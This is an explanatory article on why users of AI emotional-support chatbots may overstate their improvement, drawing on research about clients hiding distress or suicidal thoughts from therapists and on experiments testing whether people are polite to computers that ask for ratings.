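# Users who report improvement to please or reassure an AI support system

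## What a report of feeling better contains

An AI support system is a chatbot that people use for emotional support, whether it was built for therapy, companionship or general use. People who bring their distress to such a system often tell it later that they feel better. Companies and researchers collect these statements to judge whether the system helps, and developers can use them in training. Reported improvement is what a user says or scores about feeling better, which can differ from how the user feels. Masking means reporting less distress, or more improvement, than one feels. Researchers have studied masking toward chatbots very little, so most of the evidence comes from clinics, surveys and studies of older computers.

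In an invented case, a woman who cannot sleep before a hospital appointment writes to a chatbot at one in the morning. She gets some paragraphs about breathing and about what she can and cannot control, followed by a question about whether she feels any calmer. She types "thanks, I feel better now" and closes the app.

Her sentence may mean that she is less frightened than she was. It may be thanks for the effort, which she would have offered whether or not the effort worked, or a courtesy, like answering "fine" to "how are you?" It is also a convenient way to end the conversation without an argument or another round of breathing exercises. And she may have said she was calmer because the question mentioned calm. Several of these can be true at once, and the transcript would look the same in every case.

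### The biases and their names

A user's statement that she feels better is a self-report, a claim about her own state supported only by her word. Psychologists have several overlapping terms for the ways such claims go wrong.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer in the way that others approve of. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into impression management, which is deliberate, and self-deception, which is sincere. A person is managing impressions if she knows that her distress is at 7 out of 10 but writes 5 because of who will read it. She is deceiving herself if she believes the 5 because she likes to think of herself as someone who copes. Paulhus compared people's scores on several desirability scales under anonymous and public conditions, and scores rose most in public on the scales most closely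 tied to impression management. Removing the audience should therefore reduce impression management more than self-deception.

Social norms and the person asking can both influence an answer. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service* reports separate terms for the two effects. Patients show a "social desirability response" when they rate their care kindly because a kind rating seems more acceptable, and an "ingratiating response" when they do so to win favour with the people treating them. A man who is ashamed of being depressed will probably understate his depression on any form, so changing who asks may not help. It could help if he feels no such shame but doesn't want to tell a chatbot that an hour of conversation did nothing for him.

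Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term demand characteristics for cues from which participants can infer what result an investigator hopes for, and so supply it. Orne opened with a 1908 passage in which A. H. Pierce described subjects as cheerfully reporting whatever the investigator was most eager to find. The question "Are you feeling any calmer?" is such a cue, and so is a distress scale shown before and after every conversation, since most users will assume that the makers hope for improvement. Doctors give such cues too. When Ching, Dewar-Haggart and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring depression with the PHQ-9 in primary care*, interviewed 29 patients and 15 practitioners, one GP described congratulating patients whose depression scores had fallen. This is kind, and perhaps good medicine, but it also signals to patients that their next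 score should be lower.

In health surveys, courtesy bias occurs when patients hold back complaints while they are still among the people who treated them. They may fear offending staff, losing access to care or facing repercussions, according to *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care* (Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues, 2025). The study tested for this bias by asking women in Nairobi and Lusaka about their maternity care, some in person at a health facility and others by phone one to two weeks after discharge. Courtesy bias should have raised the in-person scores. After adjustment for differences between the groups, those scores were 0.75 points higher out of 90 in Nairobi and 0.44 higher in Lusaka, but neither difference was statistically significant. The samples could reliably detect only gaps of about four percentage points, and the team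 assumed that women on the phone felt no need to be courteous, although it had recruited them at the same facilities. Even so, the result counts against assuming a large courtesy bias wherever patients have a motive for one.

The asker effect is narrower. People give kinder ratings when the one they are rating is also the one asking, as when a hairdresser asks a client whether they like the cut. Researchers dispute whether people also do this with machines. The effects were large in early, small experiments on desktop computers and have been weaker since.

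### Where the reports come from

How much room these biases have depends on the channel through which a user's state reaches the system or the company behind it.

| Channel | Example | Who asks | Who seems to be listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks in the chat | "thanks, I feel better now" | Nobody, or the chatbot in passing | The chatbot |
| Mood check-ins | A distress rating from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation | The chatbot, or the app around it | The chatbot, if the question comes in its voice |
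| Symptom questionnaires | The PHQ-9 | An app, a clinic or a research team | Whoever presents the form, often a clinician |
| Reactions | A thumbs-up or a heart under a reply | The interface, without a question in words | The company, or the chatbot whose reply carries the button |
| Later surveys | A form by email a month afterwards | The company or a research team | People, with the chatbot out of the room |

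Remarks in the chat are the easiest of these to collect, because the user has already typed them. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that in coaching, counseling, companionship and interpersonal-advice conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, users' expressed sentiment typically grows more positive as the conversation goes on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), its researchers acknowledged that expressed sentiment can be a limited measure, and one of them, Miles McCain, said that they could not claim lasting emotional benefits. Users also tend to say thanks and goodbye at the end of a chat, so some rise in positive wording is likely even among those whose mood has not changed.

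Ratings at the end of a conversation are more explicit, but the chatbot often asks for them itself. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) studied an experimental chatbot that talked about films, news and pets and then asked for a score from 1 to 5. Of 760 users, 307 gave one. More agreeable users gave higher scores, though agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation. Agreeable people may have given higher scores because they had better conversations, and the users were rating a chat, not their own distress. The low response rate may matter more than the personality effect, because nobody knows how the other 60% of users would have rated the chat.

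The PHQ-9 is a more demanding instrument. It is the depression scale of the Patient Health Questionnaire, which Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues developed for medical patients. It asks how often, over the last two weeks, each of nine problems has bothered the person:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down, depressed or hopeless
- sleeping badly or too much
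- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
- thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

On the nine-item form, "not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total is between 0 and 27. *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures* sets the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. It gives the example of a 43-year-old woman with three answers at 1, two at 2 and three at 3. Her total of 16 is in the moderately severe band, for which the manual proposes active treatment. If she had moved four of her answers one column toward "not at all" out of courtesy, she would have scored 12, which is in the moderate band, where counseling and medication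 are options to consider.

Even when people don't mask their symptoms, a PHQ-9 score is an estimate. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* cites a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people that compared the usual cutoff of 10 with diagnostic interviews. Against semi-structured interviews, the cutoff identified 88% of people in a current major depressive episode and correctly ruled out 86% of those who were not in one. Some of the 12% it missed may have been playing their symptoms down, but the accuracy figures cannot show whether they were. The form also works differently depending on who presents it. With a clinic's printed form, the user is answering the clinic, but when a chatbot asks the nine questions one by one in its own voice, the user is answering the chatbot and may respond differently as a result.

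A later survey can avoid answers meant to please or reassure the chatbot if the chatbot neither runs the survey nor appears to see the results. Answers may still show ordinary social desirability bias, although Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger note in *Social Presence in Web Surveys* that self-administered computer forms generally reduce that bias on sensitive topics. A survey taken a month later will also partly reflect what happened during that month.

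### An accounting

A simple sum keeps the parts of a report separate:

reported improvement = true improvement + masking + random error

True improvement is the change in how the person feels. Masking is the part of the reported change that comes from the person making things sound better than they are. Random error includes careless taps and slight differences in what the person means by a "6" at noon and at midnight.

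Suppose a user accurately rates her distress as 8 out of 10 before a conversation. Afterwards it is 7, but she takes off two points because the replies were kind and she can tell that a lower number is the desired answer. She means to enter 5 but is in a hurry and taps 4. The app records an improvement of 4 points, of which 1 is real, 2 are masking and 1 is error.

Now suppose that a thousand users resemble her in everything but the slip. Their errors fall in both directions and largely cancel, but masking always raises the reported improvement, so averaging doesn't remove it. The average reported improvement is about 3 points, with a narrow margin of error, and two thirds of it is masking. Adding another thousand users would narrow the margin further but wouldn't bring the average closer to the true improvement.

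In a before-and-after comparison, the error from masking is the change in masking between the two ratings. If a user's distress falls from 8 to 7 and she understates it by 2 points both times, she reports 6 and then 5, and the recorded improvement of 1 point is correct. Masking inflates improvement only if it grows between the ratings. That seems plausible in emotional support, since at the start the user has a reason to make her trouble clear and has no help to be grateful for yet. Similarly, a company can compare two versions of a system fairly if users mask equally with both. Differential masking, where users mask more with one version than with the other, can make the worse version rank higher.

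Researchers can observe only the report itself, not how much each component contributes to it. To estimate the components, they have to vary something, such as who asks, and see whether the answers change.

### Polite reports and sincere ones

Masking need not involve lying. A user who types "thanks, I feel better now" may be closing the conversation in the usual way, without trying to deceive anyone. A human listener would probably not take the words as a measurement, and the problem arises when software or a researcher records them as one. The statement may also be literally true, since even a fall in distress from 8 to 7 counts as "better". The user may even be reporting a real change produced by the conversation's cues, because cues about what people are supposed to feel can produce the feeling.

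A sincere report can be wrong, sometimes because the questionnaire cannot record what changed. The PHQ-9 measures how often symptoms occur, so it missed the improvement of one patient who told Ching and colleagues that their symptoms had become less intense but no less frequent. A score can also improve when the patient does not feel better. In *Process evaluation of a stepped-care program to prevent depression in primary care*, a patient recalled hearing from the nurse that the score had improved, when it "did not feel like it had improved".

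Answers to questions about change also depend on memory and personal standards. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* describes a format used in some depression trials, in which patients compare themselves with the last visit and choose between "I feel better", "I feel about the same" and "I feel worse". *How much change is enough?*, a study of depression in UK primary care, found that patients who said they felt the same had lower symptom scores than before, and that people who started out more depressed needed a larger drop before they called themselves better. These patients reported less improvement than their questionnaires showed, which is the opposite of what masking would produce. The accounting has no separate term for sincere errors that consistently go in one direction. An analyst who looks only at the gap between a report and some better measure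 will count these errors as positive or negative masking, even though the patients masked nothing.

Gratitude is also a weak sign of improvement in ordinary therapy. Sewerynek, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires*, followed 135 young adults who had cognitive behavioural therapy by text message with human therapists. About a month after treatment, a survey asked whether the sessions had been helpful and how much the patient's symptoms and daily functioning had improved. Answers about improvement correlated moderately with the change in PHQ-9 scores (0.42 in absolute value), while answers about helpfulness correlated more weakly (0.20). By the English health service's definition, which requires both depression and anxiety scores to fall below a clinical cutoff, 48% of the patients had not recovered,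 and more than half of those still called the sessions helpful. They may have been polite, or the sessions may have helped with something that the questionnaires do not measure. The question format may also explain part of the difference between the two correlations, since patients could answer only yes or no about helpfulness but had five options for improvement.

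## What clients hide from human therapists

The best evidence on masking comes from psychotherapy, because researchers can ask clients afterwards what they hid from the therapist and why. Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber of Columbia University ran the best-known survey. They gave 547 therapy clients a list of 58 topics and asked them to select every one they had lied about in therapy, according to Love (2019) in *Sex, Dishonesty, and Psychotherapy*. Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists* reports that 93% admitted at least one lie. The most common topic was how bad they felt, which 54% had played down, followed by the severity of their symptoms, at 39%. Two other lies bear more directly on reported improvement. According to Caldwell (2022) in *Why Some People Lie in Therapy*, 29% had pretended to find therapy more effective than they did, and 29% had pretended to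 like the therapist's comments.

The 93% that journalists often quote is a poor guide to masking because a single lie on any of the 58 topics, at any time in therapy, was enough to count. A long list also probably reminds people of lies they would otherwise forget or not think of as lies. In *Lying in Psychotherapy* (Martin, 2006), only 40 of 109 surveyed graduate students in psychology and related fields who had been in therapy said they had ever lied to a therapist.

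The 54% figure is more relevant, though it counts people, not reports. Suppose 54% of clients understate their distress by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If each of them does so in one weekly rating out of ten, the average rating is about 0.1 points too low. If they do it every week, the average is about 1.1 points too low. Blanchard, Farber and Melanie Love came closer to measuring persistence in a second survey, in which they asked 798 clients about continuing dishonesty on 33 topics. Refinery29 reports that 20% were regularly dishonest about their reactions to the therapist's comments, so pretending seems to be a habit for a fair number of clients.

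Politeness gives clients a reason to hide things only if the listener can be hurt, and fear of consequences does so only if the listener can act on what they say. Clients who hide things out of shame, however, may feel that shame even without a listener.

### Sparing the therapist

Blanchard and Farber found that motives depended on the subject of the lie. For 106 lies about the therapy itself, such as pretending to find it effective or not admitting a wish to stop, Love reports that the most common motive was to be polite and avoid upsetting the therapist. For 325 lies about everything else, the usual motives were discomfort, shame and not wanting to look bad. A false "I feel better now" belongs partly in the first group because it also judges the help. Love also reviews earlier studies in which clients kept secrets because they feared revealing how little progress they had made. One 25-year-old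 told Refinery29 that she would act happy and tell her therapist the exercises had gone well when she was actually stressed because nothing had changed.

The psychologist David Rennie called this kind of behaviour client deference. In *Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling* (1994), he describes how he studied clients' unspoken reactions by replaying a tape of a counselling session to the client, asking what the client had been experiencing from moment to moment, and looking for patterns in the transcribed answers. In his work on deference, as Love summarises it, he gave two main reasons why clients hold back. They see the therapist as a real person whose feelings they could hurt. They also feel it is not their place to challenge the therapist's authority, or fear that a challenge would damage the relationship or the therapist's opinion of them. Replaying the tape can reveal small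 acts of deference that a client would never report as lies in a survey, but it cannot show how common they are among clients in general.

Deference can also mislead therapists about whether treatment is working. Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, analysed 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors, 90 of which gave a reason. In nine of the 90, the creators described faking improvement that their therapists believed was real, which often led to fewer sessions or an early end to treatment. One mocked her therapist's praise, but wrote in the caption that she had hoped the therapist would see through her. These counts don't show how often clients fake improvement, because the team searched for phrases such as "lying to my therapist" and took the most-viewed results.

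Clients may also overstate their distress when they start therapy and understate it when they finish, a pattern called the hello-goodbye effect. If a client's distress falls from 7 to 6 but they report 8 and then 4, they appear to have improved by 4 points instead of 1.

The effect is hard to isolate because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have lower scores a few weeks later anyway. Some clients also understate their symptoms at intake. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) describes a study of 355 clients at a college counseling center, 13.8% of whom denied suicidal thoughts on the intake questionnaire and then admitted them to a counselor during a full assessment.

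If clients want to spare their therapists, they should give kinder ratings when the therapist will see them. Reese, Gillaspy and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Demand Characteristics and Social Desirability on Clients’ Ratings*, tested this in an experiment with 102 clients at two sites. After each of the first three sessions, the clients filled in the Session Rating Scale, a short form about the working alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. The team randomly assigned them to three conditions:

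- The client completed the form in front of the therapist, and they discussed it immediately.
- The client completed it alone, and they discussed it at the next session.
- The client completed it alone, and the therapist never saw it.

The ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. They were unrelated to a measure of social desirability but correlated with an established measure of the alliance. Reese and colleagues concluded that neither the therapist's presence nor the knowledge that the therapist would see the scores had inflated them.

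This is the most direct test of the asker effect in therapy, and it detected no effect. The result is better evidence against a large effect than a small one, because with about 34 clients in each condition, a simple comparison of two conditions would reliably detect only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The clients were also in their first three sessions, when they had less of a relationship to protect, and they rated the alliance, not their own distress.

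Other studies have found little link between clients' ratings and social desirability. Di Malta, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The Patient-Perceived Helpfulness of Measures Scale*, asked 514 British therapy patients how helpful they had found the questionnaires used in their treatment. The correlation between their ratings and social desirability was only 0.1, or about 1% of the variation. In couples therapy, *Social Desirability, Formation of the Therapeutic Alliance, and Dyadic Adjustment* (2012) reports that social desirability was positively linked to alliance ratings among men but not women, and was not linked to change in the couple's relationship for either. These correlations would miss a client who is blunt with everyone except her therapist. In early interviews for their study, Di Malta and colleagues found that one of 15 patients had used the questionnaires to mislead the therapist.

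Although 29% of clients pretend that therapy works better than it does, ratings in Reese and colleagues' experiment did not rise when the therapist was looking. Clients may pretend mostly in conversation, where they have to answer a hopeful therapist at once, and much less on forms. Or they may inflate their ratings just as much on forms that the therapist will never see, in which case comparing the conditions would not reveal it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, researchers should trust a client's spoken thanks less than her questionnaire.

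Lying in general doesn't seem to come mainly from fondness for the therapist, either. In Martin's survey, clients with a weaker therapeutic relationship were more likely to have lied, and those who had lied were less satisfied with the outcome. If people lied mainly to protect a therapist they liked, one would expect the opposite. But Martin asked about lies of every kind, so clients could still lie about their progress out of politeness without this showing in the overall results.

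### Avoiding what the therapist might do

Suicidal thoughts are the best-studied example of something clients hide because of what the listener could do about it. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, combined 94 studies with more than a million participants. One of the team wrote in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone* that fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviours tell anyone, with an estimate of 38% for those who had them in the past month. Close to 60% of people who had died by suicide had left no documented evidence of telling someone. These figures cover telling anyone, including friends and family. They also include people who never raised the subject, which is different from denying it when asked.

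Estimates of how many people conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians vary widely. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults who had thought about suicide at some time, across 12 countries, and asked whether they had ever denied or concealed it from a doctor or clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports figures of about 37% and 38% in two large online surveys. People also conceal less alarming symptoms. In the same two surveys, 38% and 29% respectively of people who had experienced depression had withheld that from their clinician.

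Young people in treatment are no more open. In *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. According to Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% had never told their clinician about these thoughts. In Blanchard and Farber's survey, 31% of the 547 clients had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. The share must be higher among clients who had experienced such thoughts, since some of the 547 presumably never had.

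The same person may also give different answers in different settings. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of those thoughts may have passed in the meantime, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. People are not always more open without a human listener, since the students who denied suicidal thoughts on a form then told a counselor about them. A careful assessment by a person may bring out thoughts that a single item on a form misses.

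A denial may also be true when the patient makes it. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* draws on interviews with patients of Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health care organisation, who had reported no suicidal thoughts on the last question of the PHQ-9 and then attempted suicide within 60 days. NEJM Journal Watch gives the number of interviews as 26. Some patients had attempted suicide under the influence of alcohol or drugs, which had brought on new suicidal thoughts. Others had feared that the clinician would overreact, for instance by immediately suggesting hospital.

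Clients who hide suicidal thoughts from their therapist mostly say they fear the practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Blanchard collected short essays and multiple-choice answers from 107 such clients, and nearly three quarters cited these consequences. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), a later analysis of 66 such clients, puts the figure at 70%. Many of the 66 expected hospitalisation even for mild thoughts, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if someone reduced or controlled that threat. Shame was a significant but secondary motive. These clients seem to weigh the risks and benefits of telling, sometimes with an exaggerated idea of what would follow.

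Fear of consequences is not the most common reason in every study. Across the 12 countries that Peterkin and colleagues studied, the most common category was negative internal experiences, which 35.6% of concealers mentioned. In the two online surveys, more than 70% of people who had withheld something chose embarrassment. Those surveys grouped suicidality and depression with abuse and sexual assault, which may have raised the figure, and people can tick embarrassment on a checklist even if it wasn't their deciding reason. The essays gave clients more room to explain what had stopped them, but they came from a small American sample in which women and white clients were over-represented. It seems safe to say that fear of being hospitalized is a major motive among American therapy clients, but the evidence that it outranks shame in general is weaker.

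Milder consequences can also lead people to hide things. In the online surveys, people withheld information to avoid a difficult follow-up, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist. Farber told TIME that some clients hide an addiction because, once they admit it, the therapist will keep asking about it and almost insist on a plan to give it up. A client may say she is feeling fine to protect a habit or just to avoid therapy homework.

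### Shame and self-image

When researchers ask clients about secrets in general, clients most often name shame as their motive. TIME reports that 61% of participants in Blanchard and Farber's research cited embarrassment as their main reason for dishonesty. In a survey by Baumann and Hill that Love reviews, 75% of clients with a concealed secret chose "I am too ashamed or embarrassed".

That answer combines two motives, shame and embarrassment. Shame can persist in private, whereas embarrassment usually involves another person, or at least the thought of one. The two were closely mixed in the online surveys. Besides the people who chose embarrassment, 66% in one survey and 53% in the other said they had not wanted to be judged or lectured.

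Some clients also deceive themselves. The psychotherapist Amy Morin told TIME about clients who minimise their problems without really meaning to lie. She gave the example of a woman who drinks heavily every day but insists she didn't drink much that week. Two of the TikTok creators in Roske and colleagues' sample said they did not know what they were feeling. Another filmed themselves moving a pencil back and forth between "not at all" and "very often" on a symptom questionnaire, then answering "not at all" to every question. In *Deterioration in mental health*, patients who had got worse described hiding their distress as part of a wider loss of contact with their own experience, which had started in daily life and was not aimed at the therapist.

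### What could carry over to a machine

Fear of consequences could carry over to chatbots most directly, because users can feel it without believing that the machine has feelings. A user only has to believe that an honest answer might lead to something she doesn't want, such as a call to the police, a message to a parent, or a list of hotline numbers in place of the conversation she wanted. The threat is probably weaker than in a clinic, since a chatbot cannot commit anyone to hospital, so Blanchard's figures for therapy clients cannot be used to estimate how many chatbot users hold back.

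Politeness is less certain to carry over to chatbots. It could if users treat a chatbot as something they might hurt, or if they are polite out of habit without believing anything about its feelings. But Reese and colleagues found no sign that clients inflated their ratings for human therapists, who certainly can be hurt, so a large courtesy effect on a chatbot's questionnaires would be surprising. Users could still be generous in what they type during a conversation. Deference to authority could also matter if users assume that the system knows better than they do whether its exercises are working.

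Self-deception should affect what people tell an AI as much as what they tell a therapist, since it does not depend on the listener. People who are embarrassed may tell a machine more because they expect no judgement from it, or they may hold back because they picture the company's staff reading the transcript. Embarrassment and politeness are separate motives, so a user could tell a chatbot about the drinking she hides from her therapist and still assure it, out of politeness, that its advice had helped.

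## Politeness toward a machine that asks about itself

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues reported that people rated a computer more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating, even though a computer, unlike a therapist, has no feelings to hurt. If they were right and the effect extends to chatbots, a company that lets its chatbot ask "did this help?" will get some yeses from users the chatbot didn't help.

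*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) uses Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York City, to illustrate how people give kinder answers when the person asking is the one being judged. Koch used to ask crowds how he was doing. Most people would tell him he was doing well, but some of them would be more critical if a newspaper's pollster called that evening with the same question. The book argues more broadly that people automatically apply such social rules to computers and television, even when they know better.

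### The same-computer experiment

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, put a computer in the mayor's place. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later repeated their procedure and describes it in detail. (CASA is short for "computers are social actors", the theory that grew out of this work.) The experiment had four steps:

1. **Tutoring.** The computer showed each person 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the person indicated how much they already knew about it, supposedly so that the computer could choose what to show next. In reality everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
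2. **Testing.** Each person took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. They believed that every question had a correct answer, which was not true.
3. **Scoring.** The computer told everyone that they had got the same eight questions right. As it went through the questions, it also displayed praise for its own teaching.
4. **Rating.** Each person gave 21 ratings of how well adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful" described the session. One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper.

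The self-praise made it clear which answer would be polite. Otherwise the researchers avoided anything that might make the machine seem human. They used no pictures or names, and the text said "this computer", never "I". They also chose participants who used computers every day, since they should be the least likely to think a computer has feelings.

Each group had ten people. On an index out of 10, those who answered on the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on another computer. That gap of 1.1 points is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. People who answered on paper were also less positive than the same-computer group. Nass and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 30 people, which used computers that spoke.

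The team also compared how much ratings varied within each group, arguing that honest opinions of the same tutor should differ, while polite answers should be much alike. The standard deviation for each adjective averaged 2.0 among people who answered on the computer that had tutored them and 2.5 among those who answered on a different one. The team took the more uniform answers as a sign of white lies.

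That inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears, because the statistical test treated the 21 ratings as independent even though the same 20 people gave all of them. One or two unusually harsh raters in the other-computer group could have widened the spread on most of the adjectives and lowered the group's average.

Afterwards, every participant denied having been polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass took the denials as sincere and concluded that the politeness was automatic and unconscious, but people who hadn't been polite would have denied it too. Reeves and Nass also considered whether participants were sparing the programmer's feelings. Nobody reported thinking of a programmer, and those who had used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both. If they had been sparing that person's feelings, switching computers shouldn't have made them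 more candid.

### Attempts to repeat it

Other researchers looked for the effect in newer devices, with little success. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, gave 25 people seven tasks on a handheld computer or a smartphone. With the device present, people listed fewer things they liked and more that they disliked, the opposite of what politeness would predict. Their performance on the tasks seemed to affect their opinions far more than the device's presence did.

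Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *Media Equation Revisited*, used a much more human-looking machine: Max, a life-sized animated figure on a screen. Their 63 participants talked with Max for ten minutes. Max then asked some of them for their opinion of him, while the others filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing him or in another room. They rated him on competence, friendliness, naturalness and activity. People whom Max questioned rated his competence about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than people who filled in the form in front of him. None of the other comparisons was significant, including those with people in the other room, who should have felt freest to criticise. Two comparisons on each of four scales make eight tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant about a third of the time even with no real effect.

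Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied both the website and the computer in an experiment with 72 people. Changing the computer made no significant difference, but changing the website did, by about half a standard deviation. That estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to almost one standard deviation. If it is right, people are polite to the website rather than the computer, and a chatbot is more like a website than a computer.

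In *Are People Polite to Smartphones?* (2018), Carolus, Schmidt and colleagues had 108 people evaluate a smartphone by answering questions on that same phone, on another phone, or on their own phone. Ratings given on the same phone and on another phone hardly differed. People who answered on their own phone were harsher, by a little over half a standard deviation. The team had predicted this because they thought people feel closer to their own phone and are more honest with it. These participants may also have been comparing the borrowed phone with their own, which has nothing to do with politeness.

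Leichtmann and Nitsch had 107 students at a German military university chat for a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about pets and favourite colours. Pepper also told them that the bare laboratory walls made it uncomfortable. The students then rated Pepper and the conversation aloud, speaking to Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet computer. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups, and students who answered to the tablet gave the highest average ratings on both measures, although a humanlike body might be expected to draw more courtesy than a phone or tablet. The students may have enjoyed the chat and had no need to lie about it, since every group rated the conversation highly. Their ratings of Pepper itself were only middling, however, so politeness could have raised them.

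Heyselaar repeated the original procedure, including the computer's praise of itself, with 132 participants in the Netherlands. Ratings averaged 5.7 whether participants answered on the same computer or a different one. Answers were also no more uniform on the same computer, where standard deviations averaged 2.2, compared with 2.1 on the other.

A null result counts for more when the experiment could have detected a modest effect. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, each comparison would detect four times out of five, assuming equal groups where exact sizes are unavailable.

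| Experiment | Machine | People in each compared group | Reliably detectable difference | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | Desktop computer | 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Animated figure | 21 | 0.9 | 0.66 on one scale of four |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Desktop computer | 36 | 0.7 | Not significant between computers |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 36 | 0.7 | Close to zero |
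| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | 36 | 0.7 | 0.41 for liking, 0.07 for the conversation, neither significant |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 74 and 58 | 0.5 | −0.03 |

All the later experiments could have detected an effect as large as the original one, but none was large enough to rule out a small effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 people, about twice as many as they had, to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology.

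### Why the effect may have disappeared

The original result may have been a false positive, or at least greatly exaggerated. With ten people per group, a difference has to be almost a full standard deviation to count as significant, so a small real effect would either have looked large or been missed. The same laboratory did find the effect again in its second study, and two false positives are unlikely if the researchers reported everything they tried. But the published accounts don't fully match. *The Media Equation* describes a first experiment with 22 people in two groups and adds the paper questionnaire in a later one, while the 1999 article describes 30 people in three groups. The book may be describing a different run.

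Heyselaar prefers the explanation that the novelty has worn off. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly wrote documents and email, and few had used a computer that taught them something and then commented on how the lesson had gone. On this view, people are polite to machines whose social behaviour is new to them, and stop when they get used to it. Heyselaar cites positive results with a talking car navigation system in 2005 and with a lost robot that asked passers-by for help in 2016.

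The novelty explanation fits some of the failures poorly. Nobody in Goldstein and colleagues' study had used a handheld computer, and only five of Leichtmann and Nitsch's 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment. Both groups met something new, yet neither was polite to it in the expected way. Heyselaar also counts a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer novel, though most people at the time had probably never talked to one. If researchers decide which machines were novel only after they see the results, they can use novelty to explain almost any result.

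People in 2022 may also have been less likely than people in 1994 to see two computers as separate. They might have assumed that both sent their answers to the same place, and so been polite on both. Heyselaar raises this possibility, and the averages fit it, since both Dutch groups gave ratings close to those of the polite group in the original study (5.7 and 5.6) and well above the candid group's 4.5. But the Dutch participants, tested in a different country three decades later, may just have liked the tutor more. A group answering on paper would have helped settle this, but Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. The harsher ratings that people gave on their own phones in Carolus and colleagues' experiment would also make sense if participants saw the laboratory's phones as belonging together.

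A false positive seems the most likely explanation for the size of the original effect. The most worrying explanation for anyone who wants honest ratings today is that users assume their answers are shared. A user who believes that everything in an app goes to the same company or model has no reason to be franker on a separate screen.

Three experiments (by Carolus and colleagues, Leichtmann and Nitsch, and Heyselaar) compared the answers people gave to the device they had used with the answers they gave to a similar one. The average effect was, very roughly, less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the direction of politeness, and the results are hard to reconcile with a true average effect above about 0.3 standard deviations. If users' distress ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, those figures correspond to 0.2 and 0.6 points. A particular user might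 still report two points less distress to be kind, but few people can be doing so merely because the machine that asks is the one they have just used.

### Chatbots that can hold a conversation

The machines in these experiments followed scripts rather than using language models, and the longest recorded conversation lasted ten minutes. An AI support system replies to what a user has written, in the first person and often with apparent concern, and some users return to it every night for months. It gives them plenty of the social cues that Nass and colleagues deliberately removed. If courtesy depends on feeling that someone is there, one would expect users to be more courteous to a chatbot than to a desktop computer that taught trivia.

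The experiments provide little evidence that people are more polite to machines that seem more human. Max, which had a face and a body, received one higher rating out of four, and Pepper received none despite being physically present. In the original experiments, Reeves and Nass found that a human voice made people no more polite than plain text did. Chatbots are now about as familiar to many people as desktop computers were in 2022, so if Heyselaar is right about novelty, any effect may already be fading.

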